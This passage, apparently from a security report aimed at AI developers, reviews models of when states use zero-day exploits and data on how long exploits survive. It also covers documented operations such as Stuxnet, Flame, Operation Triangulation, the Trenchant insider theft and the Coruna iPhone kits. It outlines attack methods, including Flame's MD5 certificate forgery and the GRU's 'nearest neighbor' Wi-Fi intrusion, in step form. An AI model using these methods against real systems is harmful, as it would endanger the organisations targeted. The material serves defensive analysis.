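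How much the stakes vary also affects when to use an exploit. For a criminal who sells stolen card numbers, the stakes change little from month to month, and Axelrod and Iliev find that such an owner should use an exploit as soon and for as long as possible. States face rare events that matter far more than ordinary ones. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with the other numbers unchanged, the best policy is to wait for an 8. If each face is worth ten times the one before, the owner should wait for the highest face.

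Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders against judging their own vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate. An intelligence service that would never risk a good exploit to read a developer's routine email might well risk it to copy the weights of a leading model.

Axelrod and Iliev also apply their model to real cases, with mixed results. They note that Chinese military hackers often spied on foreign companies when the stakes were only moderate, and were often discovered. China denies the spying. Under the model, the hackers should have waited. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that they may have expected their tools to go stale soon, or expected some victims to take years to notice. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody measured either.

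In another case, which involved no hacking, China stopped exporting rare-earth minerals in September 2010 during a dispute over a detained trawler captain. China controlled 97% of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Importers then began investing in production elsewhere, so the threat would not work as well again. China's control of exports had very high persistence and very low stealth, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used it too early. If unexpected timing can be explained either by different values of *P* and *S* or as a mistake, the cases illustrate the model rather than test it.

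### When discovery does lasting harm

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that "stakes" are hard to define because every situation looks high-stakes in a tense political climate. They also think Axelrod and Iliev's model should explicitly count losses, such as the damage to US-German relations after the alleged US bugging of the German chancellor's phone came out. Axelrod and Iliev allow for such losses as part of *G(T)*, but their examples leave them out.

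In Paulson and Griffin's variation, the owner chooses a time *τ* at which to deploy the exploit. It then collects a gain *G* in each period until the victim discovers it, and suffers a loss *L*, a negative number, in each period afterwards:

V(τ) = (wP)^τ × G(τ) + the sum over later periods *t* of w^t × [G(t) × S^(t−τ) + L(t) × (1 − S^(t−τ))]

If gains and losses stay the same over time, the best choice is to deploy the exploit now or never. Waiting only reduces the gain, so an operation that isn't worth starting now won't be worth starting later. Suppose the gain is 5 per period, stealth is 0.5 and the discount is 0.9. With a loss of 1 per period after discovery, deploying now is worth about 0.9. With a loss of 1.2, it is worth about −0.7, so the exploit should not be used. A government that expects slightly more diplomatic damage may therefore never use a working exploit.

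Paulson and Griffin also let the gains drift up or down at random, and simulated 10,000 runs of ten periods. Small movements mostly favoured deploying in the last period, while large ones favoured deploying almost at once. They conclude that uncertainty about future gains encourages early use. This result is weaker than the now-or-never rule, partly because they picked the best moment in each run after seeing the whole run, which no real service can do. Also, when losses outweigh gains, the last period may come out best only because it postpones the losses, in which case it would be better never to deploy.

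Their result seems to contradict Axelrod and Iliev, who find that waiting is better when large stakes are rare. The results differ because the stakes change differently over time. If stakes are set by rolling a die, a low roll this year doesn't affect next year's, so it makes sense to wait for a higher one. When stakes drift randomly, the best guess at tomorrow's gain is today's.

### How long exploits survive

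The best public evidence on how long zero-days last is RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which analysed 207 exploits from a private research group, called BUSBY in the study. Some of the group's researchers had worked for states, and states used many of its products. The data cover 2002 to 2016, and more than half of the flaws were still publicly unknown at the end of that period.

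| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average life after discovery | 6.9 years |
| A quarter had died by | 1.5 years |
| A quarter were still alive after | 9.5 years |
| Others found and disclosed within a year | 5.7% |
| Others found and disclosed within 90 days | 0.87% |
| Median time to build a working exploit | 22 days |

Many of the exploits were still alive, so Ablon and Bogart had to estimate lifespans with the methods medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study. Their 95% range of 5.39 to 8.84 years can only describe the average lifespan, although they apply it to "any given exploit", because half of all exploits last either less than 1.5 years or more than 9.5.

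An exploit's life can end when another researcher reports the flaw, when someone posts it online as an ordinary bug without realising that it affects security, or when programmers accidentally remove it while rewriting the code. In the last case, the exploit still works against anyone running the old version. Some flaws are unlikely ever to be fixed because the vendor no longer maintains the product. Ablon and Bogart found no kind of flaw that reliably lasted longer than the others, though their sample was too small to rule one out.

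The 22 days cover turning a known flaw into a working exploit, but not finding the flaw. About 31% of the exploits took a week or less, 10% took more than 90 days, and one took 955 days. An owner with a few spare flaws could therefore often replace a lost exploit within weeks. Ablon and Bogart suggest that an attacker may need only a few flaws in reserve for each product because they last so long.

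The 5.7% collision rate depends heavily on the length of time chosen. Ablon explains the method in slides for a talk with the same title as the study. She divides the 14 years into intervals and, at the end of each, calculates the share of exploits in the stock that others have disclosed. She removes those exploits before the next interval, then takes the median share across all the intervals. Treating the 14 years as a single interval gives 40%. Both figures come from the same data, so a collision rate means very little without a time period.

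The yearly rate of 5.7% is also hard to reconcile with the lifespans. If exploits died at a constant rate and lasted 6.9 years on average, about 13.5% would die each year, more than twice the reported rate. This may be partly because the 5.7% is a median of yearly shares that varied widely, and because the average lifespan was calculated from only 127 of the exploits. The lifespan is the safer guide for the timing model, and it implies a persistence of about 0.87.

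These findings all depend on data from one supplier that RAND has not named, so outsiders can't check how it chose the data. The supplier also withheld roughly 20 to 30 exploits as too sensitive, and these may have been most like a state's best tools. Ablon cautions that the results apply only to similar collections of exploits.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objects that RAND measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy want to know how often a rival finds a flaw and keeps it secret. This matters for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, but much less for deciding when to use one, because the exploit still works if a rival is also keeping the flaw secret.

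### How often others find the same flaw

Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm independently found it within days of each other. Such coincidences suggest that a flaw won't necessarily stay hidden just because it has so far.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how many of more than 2,600 reported flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL had been reported by more than one party. Their final estimate was 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

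These numbers followed a correction. The original version, published in July 2017, put Chrome's rediscovery rate at 12.57% within 60 days. That same month, Herr and Schneier acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017) that many of the supposed duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Their first recount gave 6% to 9% for Chrome. Slides for a joint panel with Ablon, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, give 6.2%, or 108 flaws out of 1,739. The October revision gave 10.8% after a further manual check.

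Even the final figure depends on a debatable choice. Herr and colleagues count a flaw as rediscovered if both an outsider and Google's testing system found it, because Google runs the system to find flaws before attackers do. That is reasonable for estimating how long a flaw will last, but less so for estimating how often two attackers find the same one.

They also withdrew the original version's suggestion that up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws the NSA had kept secret and others had then found. They had reached that figure by applying their rediscovery rate to an outside estimate that the agency held 50 to 250 flaws. Herr and Schneier later called this "at best, a thought experiment", because nobody outside the agency knows which kinds of flaws it keeps. If the agency did hold 50 to 250 flaws, others would disclose about three to 14 of them a year at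 RAND's rate of 5.7%, and about six to 32 at 12.7%.

The two studies can both be right because they looked at different kinds of flaws. RAND followed exploits that a skilled group had kept secret, while Herr and colleagues studied flaws already reported to the software's maker, which are probably easier to find on average. The 12.7% figure also isn't a yearly rate, since more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Rediscovery rates also vary a lot between software products. In the OpenSSL sample, only two of 85 flaws (2.4%) had a second discoverer.

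### What the measurements imply for timing

The dispute makes little difference to when an owner should use an exploit. If 5.7%, 13.5% or 21.9% of exploits became unusable each year, persistence would be about 0.94, 0.87 or 0.78. In the original die game, with stealth at half of persistence, the owner should wait for a roll of at least 3 in the first two cases and at least 2 in the last.

Stealth is harder to measure. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that the average zero-day attack lasted 312 days before the flaw became known. If the risk of discovery is constant, an exploit in use would have about a 31% chance of staying undiscovered for a year. The chance may be higher for careful states, since the average includes only attacks that somebody eventually discovered.

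In the version of the game where the stakes double with each face, 0.87 and 0.31 give a threshold of 16. The owner would use the exploit in only one year out of three, and about one exploit in five would stop working before it was ever used. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because the stakes are invented, but they show how a service that makes good decisions can hold a large reserve and lose part of it unseen.

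### The zero-days found in use in 2025

Each year, Google counts the zero-days that attackers are known to have used. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Google could attribute 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). SecurityWeek separates the definite attributions from the likely ones.

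| User | Zero-days in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Commercial surveillance vendors | 18 (15 definite, 3 likely) |
| State espionage groups | 15 (12 definite, 3 likely) |
| Groups after money | 9 (confirmed or likely) |
| Unknown | 48 |

Google attributed more zero-days to surveillance vendors than to state groups for the first time since it began counting. Vendors such as NSO Group sell to governments, so states probably used some of the vendors' 18, and the change doesn't mean that states are losing interest. Among the state groups, those linked to China used at least ten, twice as many as in 2024. Google attributed none to North Korea, down from five the year before.

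The total counts flaws rather than operations, and several attacks on phones needed three or more flaws. It also excludes flaws whose use nobody detected. Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 for routers, gateways and other devices at the edge of a network is probably too low, because attacks on these devices are hard to detect. Browser flaws fell below 10% of the total, possibly because browsers became more secure, attackers became more careful, or both.

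All 90 flaws now have patches, so the count covers exploits that have already been caught and doesn't directly measure how many are still in reserve. A low count could mean that states have few exploits, are waiting for higher stakes to use them, or are good at hiding them.

### What the US government says about withholding flaws

A government that discovers a flaw can tell the software's maker, which protects everyone who uses the product, or keep the flaw for its own operations. The United States decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh the two. In 2014, after Heartbleed, the White House cybersecurity coordinator Michael Daniel published some of the questions they consider, which Ablon and Bogart reprint. They include:

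- how widely important US systems use the software
- how much harm an enemy could do with the flaw
- how badly the government needs the intelligence, and whether it can get it another way
- whether it could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it
- how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether the government would know if they exploited it

When an agency asks whether it could get the intelligence another way, it is applying the cheapest-route argument from the attacker's side. If phishing would work, the flaw is worth less to the agency, which then has more reason to disclose it.

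According to the panel slides from Herr, Ablon and colleagues, the process had led to disclosure of more than 91% of flaws. That percentage doesn't show how many flaws the government keeps or how useful they are. For example, an agency could disclose 91 minor flaws and keep nine that get it into almost any network.

Low rediscovery rates strengthen the case for keeping flaws secret. Ablon and Bogart write that the rates might be low because flaws are so plentiful that fixing one hardly helps, or because they are so hard to find that nobody else is likely to find the same one. Either explanation would support secrecy, but they add that any chance of an enemy finding the flaw may be too much if the harm would be severe. Herr, who estimated a higher rate, told CyberScoop that if rediscovery is that common, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each one more strictly.

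An AI developer can't rely on this process to learn about flaws in its systems. Its own government may be keeping some of them secret, and rival governments have no reason to tell it about the ones they find.

### What AI bug-finding does to the reserve

The rediscovery and lifespan data above end by 2017, before AI could search code for serious flaws. Google's 2025 count of 90 shows no obvious break from the previous four years, which ranged from 60 to 100. In March 2026, Charrier and colleagues, who investigate zero-days professionally, predicted that AI would help attackers find flaws and build exploits faster that year, and help vendors find and fix flaws first. They didn't predict which side would gain more.

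Axelrod and Iliev predicted from their timing model that any increase in bug-hunting would reduce persistence and lead owners to lower their thresholds and use exploits sooner. Cheaper discovery also makes a lost exploit easier to replace. If the owner can always replace it at a cost *C* lower than *V*, the loss is only *C*, and the rule becomes to use the exploit when the stakes are at least *w(P − S)C*.

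The table applies this to the doubling stakes, with stealth kept at 0.31. The replacement cost is in the same units as the stakes.

| Situation | Lowest stakes worth using the exploit for |
|---|---|
| Persistence 0.87, no replacement | 16 |
| Persistence 0.6, no replacement | 8 |
| Persistence 0.4, no replacement | 2 |
| Persistence 0.87, replacement costs 5 | 4 |
| Persistence 0.6, replacement costs 5 | 2 |

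Both effects give attackers more reason to use zero-days early, so a developer might see more zero-day attacks even if attackers had become no more capable.

Whether AI enlarges or shrinks the reserve depends on whether it speeds up finding flaws more than removing them. Suppose a service finds ten exploits a year and uses none of them. With a persistence of 0.87, its stock would settle at about 77. If AI-assisted defenders cut persistence to 0.6, the stock would shrink to 25. The service would need AI to help it find about 31 exploits a year to keep its stock at 77.

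Zero-days may not last as long in future. Ablon and Bogart suggest that collision rates may have been low partly because public bug hunters and private teams searched differently. Public bug hunters relied more on automated testing, which tends to find different flaws from the slow manual analysis that private teams do. If both groups run similar AI models over the same code, they will probably find more of the same flaws.

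It is less clear how far defenders can reduce the supply of undiscovered flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) studied the reward programmes for Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, and concluded that finding and fixing flaws makes it harder for attackers to find others. But researchers found more than 800 serious problems in Chrome and over 400 in Firefox from 2009 to 2012, and Axelrod and Iliev expected new versions to keep adding to the supply. AI that helps programmers write code faster could also add to it.

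A flaw that defenders find still has to be fixed. Verizon's median of 43 days for a full fix, given earlier, leaves attackers plenty of time after a patch comes out. Products that nobody maintains will not get a patch at all, however good the tools for finding their flaws become. States may therefore shift their reserve of exploits toward old software and network devices, where an exploit can still work for years.

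Attackers can also add to their supply of zero-days by stealing material that helps them find new ones. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which spies linked to China used the BRICKSTORM implant to target technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code and internal development documents. Google thinks the spies could use these to find new flaws in the companies' products. Stolen source code would be more useful to an attacker now that AI can read large amounts of code quickly. It would also let the attacker look for flaws in code that outside bug hunters can't inspect because the vendor has never published it.

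## Operations in which states used their best tools

Under the timing model, a state should use a rare exploit only when the stakes are high, and under the cheapest-route argument, only when it also has no easier way to reach the target. Four operations seem to meet both conditions, and analysts have examined their tools in detail. Leaks have since revealed more of what states were holding in reserve.

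### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet program sabotaged centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Several governments feared that Iran wanted the uranium for nuclear weapons. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so an outsider could not log in remotely with a stolen password. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien found in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) that Stuxnet was designed to rewrite the code on the controllers that run industrial machines and hide the changes from the operators.

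Stuxnet crossed the air gap on removable drives that people carried between computers, and it exploited four zero-days. Mueller and Yadegari add in *The Stuxnet Worm* that the worm's makers signed its drivers with two stolen certificates and needed to know the target's equipment well.

The attackers seem to have first tried to spread Stuxnet without a zero-day. iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected* reports that a version from June 2009 relied on Autorun, a Windows feature that could start a program when someone plugged in a drive, but did not spread well enough. Later versions used a zero-day for the same step. The flaws were also less secret than the count of four zero-days suggests. Security researchers had noticed some of them by late 2008 but had not seen how an attacker might combine them.

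Stuxnet's wider spread probably made discovery more likely. In June 2010, VirusBlokAda, a security firm in Belarus, found it while examining computers in Iran that kept restarting. Much of the early coverage was about the zero-day, according to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), and it took longer to work out what the program was for. Researchers later identified an older version that someone had submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, so the operation had escaped notice for at least two and a half years.

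### Flame

Flame was a spying program that copied documents and recorded conversations, mostly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Investigators found it in May 2012 while looking for a different program that had been wiping Iranian computers. By then, Flame had been in use for at least two years.

Flame could pass itself off as a Windows update because it carried a forged Microsoft signature. A digital signature covers a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, and not the file itself. If two files have the same hash, a signature on one is valid for the other. MD5, an old method of computing hashes, was known to allow such collisions. The attackers used this weakness in four steps:

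1. They prepared two certificates, one that looked harmless and one that would let them sign Windows software.
2. They calculated extra data for each certificate so that both had the same MD5 hash.
3. They got Microsoft to sign the harmless one through a service that still used MD5.
4. They moved that signature to the other certificate and used it to sign Flame.

An infected computer could pose as Windows Update to other computers on its network, and even a fully patched machine would accept the file it sent.

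Academic researchers had published a way to do the second step, known as a chosen-prefix collision, and had used it to create a fake certificate authority. Fillinger and Stevens report in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* that Flame's makers used a different method from the attacks in the public literature. Stevens told eWeek, in *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort*, that the attackers had probably been working on the method before June 2009. The slides *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame* estimate that the attack was perhaps 10 to 100 times as difficult as the researchers' demonstration, partly because the request had to reach Microsoft's server at the right moment.

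Flame's forgery used new mathematics, but it was possible because Microsoft had overlooked one service. The company knew that MD5 was weak and had been replacing it for years. Flame's operators used the forgery sparingly, to spread within networks they had already entered.

### The Equation Group's disk implants

In February 2015, Kaspersky described a set of spying tools whose makers it called the Equation Group. According to VandenBrink, a security instructor, some of the malware dates back to 2001, so the group worked for about 14 years before anyone described it publicly. Kaspersky came across one of the group's tools while investigating another spying program, on a computer in the Middle East that several other groups had also infected.

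Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) reports two modules that could reprogram a hard drive's firmware, the built-in software that runs the drive. An implant there can survive even if the owner erases the disk and reinstalls everything. It is also very hard to find, because any check of the firmware has to go through the firmware itself, which the attacker controls.

These modules were extremely rare on victims' computers, and Kaspersky thinks the group probably used them only a few times. Most victims got more ordinary implants. The method of infection could also be quite simple. In one case Kaspersky describes, a scientist received a disc of pictures after a 2009 conference in Houston, and the disc infected his computer.

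### Operation Triangulation

Operation Triangulation attacked iPhones from 2019 until 2023. The attackers sent a message with a malicious attachment, which worked without the victim opening it. They used four zero-days, one of which involved a hardware feature that Apple had not documented. This feature let them bypass a protection in the phone's chip that guards the memory even after an attacker has taken over much of the software (Kaspersky, 2023). It is still unclear how they knew about the feature.

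Many of the known victims worked for Kaspersky. The company has exposed many state spying tools, so an intelligence service with access to its employees' phones could have learned which operations the company was about to expose. Phishing them would also have been risky, because they might have recognised the attempt and analysed the malware.

Kaspersky caught the attackers anyway, after noticing suspicious traffic from several iPhones on its own office Wi-Fi. Its researchers could not look inside the phones directly, so they examined backups. Schneier says in *Operation Triangulation* that they used file dates in the backups to reconstruct what had happened. Few other companies would have had both the monitoring and the people to do this. An AI developer whose researchers carried the same phones might well not have noticed the attack.

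### Who was behind the four operations

No government has publicly accepted responsibility for any of them, and the evidence for the usual attributions varies a lot.

| Operation | Usually blamed | Main public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | United States and Israel | Press reports citing unnamed officials | Widely accepted, never officially confirmed |
| Flame | United States and Israel | Press reports citing unnamed officials | Never officially confirmed |
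| Equation Group | The NSA | A leaked NSA catalogue, an anonymous former employee, shared techniques | Widely accepted, never officially confirmed |
| Triangulation | United States | An accusation by the Russian government | Disputed |

Woodward (2015) pointed out in *Malware infecting hard disk firmware remained hidden for 15 years* that Kaspersky's report on the Equation Group did not mention the NSA, although news reports blamed the agency. The digital-rights group EFF notes that Reuters then found a former NSA employee who said the agency had made the malware. A leaked NSA catalogue supports this, as it lists a product called IRATEMONK that hides code in hard-drive firmware, which closely matches what Kaspersky found.

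The case against the United States over Triangulation is weaker. Russia said the Americans had hacked thousands of phones to spy on diplomats, and accused Apple of helping. BGR's *Most Sophisticated iPhone Attack Ever Used A Hidden Hardware Feature* says Russia offered no evidence, and The Record's *Spyware attack chain used previously unknown iPhone hardware feature, report says* reports that Apple denied the accusation. Kaspersky said in 2023 that it could not link the attack to any known group. Code found in 2026 has made an American connection more plausible, as described below.

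### The Shadow Brokers and Vault 7

An operation reveals the tools a state chose to use, but a leak can also reveal tools the state was holding in reserve or using undetected.

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools that it said came from the Equation Group. Kaspersky found that the code matched the malware it had described the year before. The first batch included an exploit for Cisco firewalls that Cisco had not known about. The newest files were from 2013, so the exploit had remained usable for at least three years.

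The best-known exploit, EternalBlue, became public in April 2017. It attacked a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched only a month earlier. Many organisations had not installed the patch, and within months other attackers had used the exploit in the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks. Jacobs's *Leaked government-grade iPhone hacking tools now used to steal crypto and data* describes EternalBlue as stolen from the NSA, which has not publicly confirmed this.

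Before the leak, outsiders knew about some of the Equation Group's implants but had not publicly reported EternalBlue in use. Yet the Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had been using it for more than five years. If that is right, the agency used one of its most productive exploits for years without leaving a public trace.

A rival may have discovered one of the leaked tools before the public did. Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had used a version of it in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec suggested that the group had copied the tool from an attack it observed. The group had no reason to warn anyone else, since publishing the tool would have ended its own use of it.

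Vault 7 was a collection of CIA documents that WikiLeaks began to publish in March 2017. The documents described tools for phones, computers and televisions, but WikiLeaks held back most of the working code. Symantec recognised some of the tools as those of a group it had tracked for three years under the name Longhorn, which had attacked at least 40 targets in 16 countries. The firm had therefore seen part of the arsenal in use without knowing whose it was. The origin of the documents is better established than that of the Shadow Brokers' files, because a US court later convicted a former CIA employee, Joshua Schulte, of leaking them.

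Neither leak can be used to estimate reliably what share of the tools had gone unseen. The thieves took only what they could reach and chose what to publish, and a security firm that recognises a tool may not disclose it. The CIA acknowledged in its review that it might still not have known about the theft if a foreign state had taken the files without publishing them.

### An insider at Trenchant

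Trenchant, part of the US defence contractor L3Harris, makes zero-day exploits and other hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Peter Williams, its general manager from October 2024, had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. In October 2025, he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* says the trade secrets included at least eight exploit components, which he sold to a Russian broker. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

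The US government has confirmed most of the important facts, but the Justice Department did not name the employer. Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) identified it as Trenchant. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reported that the Treasury named Operation Zero as the buyer and said it had resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user".

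Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network (one with no internet connection). Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* that Williams copied files to a portable drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. He then moved them to his own computer, removed anything that identified him or Trenchant, and sent them to the broker. He made his first deal in April 2022. Trenchant learned only in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components, and it then had Williams oversee the employee who investigated. In June 2025, while the FBI was investigating the thefts, Williams sold another tool.

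His contracts promised him more than $4 million, or roughly $500,000 per tool, and he received about $1.3 million. He admitted that the company had lost $35 million, although Zetter notes that the basis for this figure is unclear. The broker got tools made for the US government and its allies without finding any flaws itself. Buying from a well-placed employee may be the cheapest way for a foreign state to get such tools.

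The Justice Department said that hackers had probably used the stolen tools against many victims, but it named none. In *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, Zetter cites court documents in which Williams's lawyer said that Williams had access to everything Trenchant made but sold only what he thought least likely to do harm. The lawyer was asking for leniency, but if his claim is true, even this theft revealed only the less dangerous part of one contractor's stock.

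### Coruna and other iPhone kits

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (March 2026) described a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. The exploits formed five complete chains, each able to take over a phone when its owner visited a web page. Google saw three groups use the kit within a year.

| First seen by Google | Users | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of a surveillance company | Carefully selected people |
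| Summer 2025 | Suspected Russian spies | Selected iPhone users visiting Ukrainian websites |
| End of 2025 | Criminals operating from China | Anyone with a vulnerable iPhone who visited their fake finance sites |

The last group used the kit to steal cryptocurrency. It once carelessly left a test version online, which helped Google by revealing the developers' own names for the exploits. Google doesn't know how the kit passed between the groups, but suspects a second-hand market.

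Each group was less careful than the one before, which is consistent with the timing model for an ageing exploit. Apple had fixed the newest browser flaw in the kit in January 2024, so by 2025 the exploits worked only on phones that people had not updated. Google therefore first captured the kit a year after it was most effective. Google could not match 11 of the 23 exploits to a CVE number, so a count based on the public catalogue of flaws would have missed them.

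Kaspersky's *Coruna* found that one of the kit's five kernel exploits, which take over the core of the phone's operating system, was an updated version of one from Operation Triangulation. All five shared the same underlying code, and the developers had written two of them after Kaspersky exposed Triangulation in 2023. Kaspersky (2026) is confident that the same author created the kernel exploits in the kit and in Triangulation.

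Discovery therefore harmed these developers less than it might seem. They lost some flaws when Apple patched them, but they kept the framework and could fit new ones into it. As in the timing model, they had more reason to use the next exploit because it was easier to replace.

*Coruna Executive Summary* (2026), by the mobile security firm iVerify, states that Coruna came from the United States. The firm's cofounder, a former NSA employee, was slightly more cautious, calling an American origin "very likely" and pointing to the native English in the code and its similarity to other tools attributed to the US government. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report in which two anonymous former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit.

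Officials have established only that Williams stole tools from Trenchant. They have not established that Trenchant helped make Coruna or that Coruna shares an author with Triangulation, and the case for Russia's accusation against the Americans depends on both. Court records don't identify the tools Williams sold, and no official has linked them to Coruna. Even if Trenchant wrote the exploits, that would not show who used them against Kaspersky, because Trenchant also supplies US allies.

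Other kits have spread since, including DarkSword, which attacks iPhones in a similar way. *DarkSword/Coruna Open Directory Finding Report* (Lake, 2026) dates its first public description to March 2026. *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп* (Antipov, 2026) reports that its code reached GitHub by accident and that seven or eight independent groups were using it by August. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) reports that criminals spread kits from both families through online advertisements in more than 47 countries, and ties over 480 advertising domains to the operation between May and November.

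An AI developer that finds an iPhone exploit of this quality on an employee's phone can therefore no longer assume that a state sent it, since the attacker may be a thief looking for cryptocurrency.

### What the operations share

In all four operations, the attackers wanted something cheaper methods were unlikely to get them. Deceiving an employee might have got them into an office computer at Natanz, but it could not have changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens looked normal. Flame's forged update infected well-maintained computers without any mistake by their users. A disk implant stayed in place after the victim found and removed ordinary malware.

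The attackers kept their rare tools for the steps that needed them and still used simpler methods elsewhere, such as removable drives at Natanz and the conference disc.

It is harder to show that the stakes were unusually high. Stuxnet is the clearest case, because other evidence shows how much governments cared about Iran's nuclear programme. For the others, we risk circular reasoning if we infer that a target mattered because somebody used an expensive tool on it. The Equation Group is a better test because it had both common and rare implants, and used the disk modules on very few victims. Triangulation fits less well. If Russia's claim of thousands of infected phones is true, the attackers were not saving their exploits for a few exceptional targets.

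The sample also contains only operations that someone found, and in each case something went wrong for the attackers or they were unlucky. Stuxnet ended up on computers that kept restarting. Investigators found Flame and the Equation Group's tools while looking for something else, and Triangulation's operators chose victims who monitored their own network unusually well. (How far one can reason from such a sample is the subject of a later section.)

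Security firms from Russia and Belarus played a large part in discovering all four operations, and they have many customers in countries that the United States and its allies spy on. This may be why all four operations are usually blamed on the United States, alone or with Israel. The pattern does not show that China and Russia lack comparable capabilities. Russia ran the elaborate SolarWinds operation for many months before an American security firm uncovered it.

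## Physical access, altered hardware and human agents

Security firms uncovered all four of those operations by studying malicious software. A spy who joins an office's Wi-Fi from the car park, alters a router before delivery or pays an employee to copy files may leave no such software for them to study.

These methods rarely appear in breach statistics because Mandiant and Verizon draw heavily on investigations that start with something unusual on a company's network. When a malicious employee opens files that the job allows, the activity looks like normal work. If a router was altered before it arrived, monitoring software has no record of its normal behaviour to compare against. Verizon also excludes thefts by employees from its ranking of entry routes.

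Many of these cases also go to government counterintelligence services, which may say nothing for years. RAND reports that many of the national security experts it spoke to knew of attacks by highly resourced states, and that the vast majority of these attacks had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, and only six of RAND's 32 interviewees were government security officials, so "many" may mean a handful of people. But the claim is consistent with the cases below, most of which became public through a leak, a prosecution or a government announcement.

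### Close access

In April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, parked a hired car next to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The organisation had been helping Britain investigate the poisoning of a former Russian spy. TechSpot reports that the officers had hidden equipment in the boot for attacking the organisation's Wi-Fi. Dutch military intelligence stopped them before they got in.

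The four officers had diplomatic passports, so the Dutch expelled them instead of putting them on trial. The newspapers NRC and Tages-Anzeiger reported the expulsions in September, and in October the Dutch government published the officers' names and evidence of their earlier trips. US prosecutors charged them and three other GRU officers the same day. Russia called the visit routine. Now that their names were public, the four could hardly work undercover abroad again.

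Koessel, Adair and Lancaster (2024), in *The Nearest Neighbor Attack*, described how Russian intruders achieved much the same thing from thousands of miles away. The three worked for the security firm Volexity, which spent about six weeks investigating an intrusion at an organisation in Washington, D.C. The intruders wanted information on Ukraine, according to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'*, and the intrusion began in early 2022, just before Russia's full-scale invasion. They got in as follows:

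1. They obtained working passwords for the target. Its internet services also required a second proof of identity, but its Wi-Fi did not.
2. They broke into another organisation close enough to pick up that Wi-Fi.
3. They looked there for a computer with both a cable connection and a wireless adapter.
4. They turned on the adapter and used a stolen password to join the target's network.

TechSpot reports that the intruders went through as many as three networks to reach the target, and kept trying to get back in after Volexity discovered them. MITRE's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign* adds that they exploited a zero-day in Windows. TechTarget calls the flaw "previously known", which was true by the time of the report, since Microsoft had patched it in October 2022.

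The attackers moved on to the Wi-Fi after the target closed the cheaper route by protecting its internet logins. Volexity told SecurityWeek that the method offers the benefits of close access without the risk that someone will identify or detain the operator. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that sending an operator to the site costs $200,000 and carries a 10% chance of an arrest that would do $5 million of harm to the service. The expected cost is $700,000, leaving aside any lost tools. If going through a neighbour costs $300,000 and carries a 10% chance of a public accusation that would do $500,000 of harm, the expected cost is $350,000, half that of the trip.

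Western governments have linked these intruders to the same GRU unit as some of the men in The Hague. It would make sense if the unit had changed its method after 2018 to protect its officers, but two cases are too few to establish that, and the unit may have used both methods all along.

### Altered equipment

A state can also alter a device before the target switches it on. In May 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document from June 2010, leaked by Edward Snowden. It described how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to chosen customers, installed implants at a secret location, then repacked the devices and sent them on. Photographs showed agency staff opening a box from Cisco, which said it had not known about the practice. In one case, an altered device first contacted the agency several months after the interception.

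A state that owns the manufacturer can reach every customer, whereas intercepting parcels works on only one shipment at a time. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. They rigged many of the machines so that they could read the customers' encrypted messages. The Germans left the partnership in the 1990s, and the CIA continued until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in February 2020, drawing largely on a leaked CIA history.

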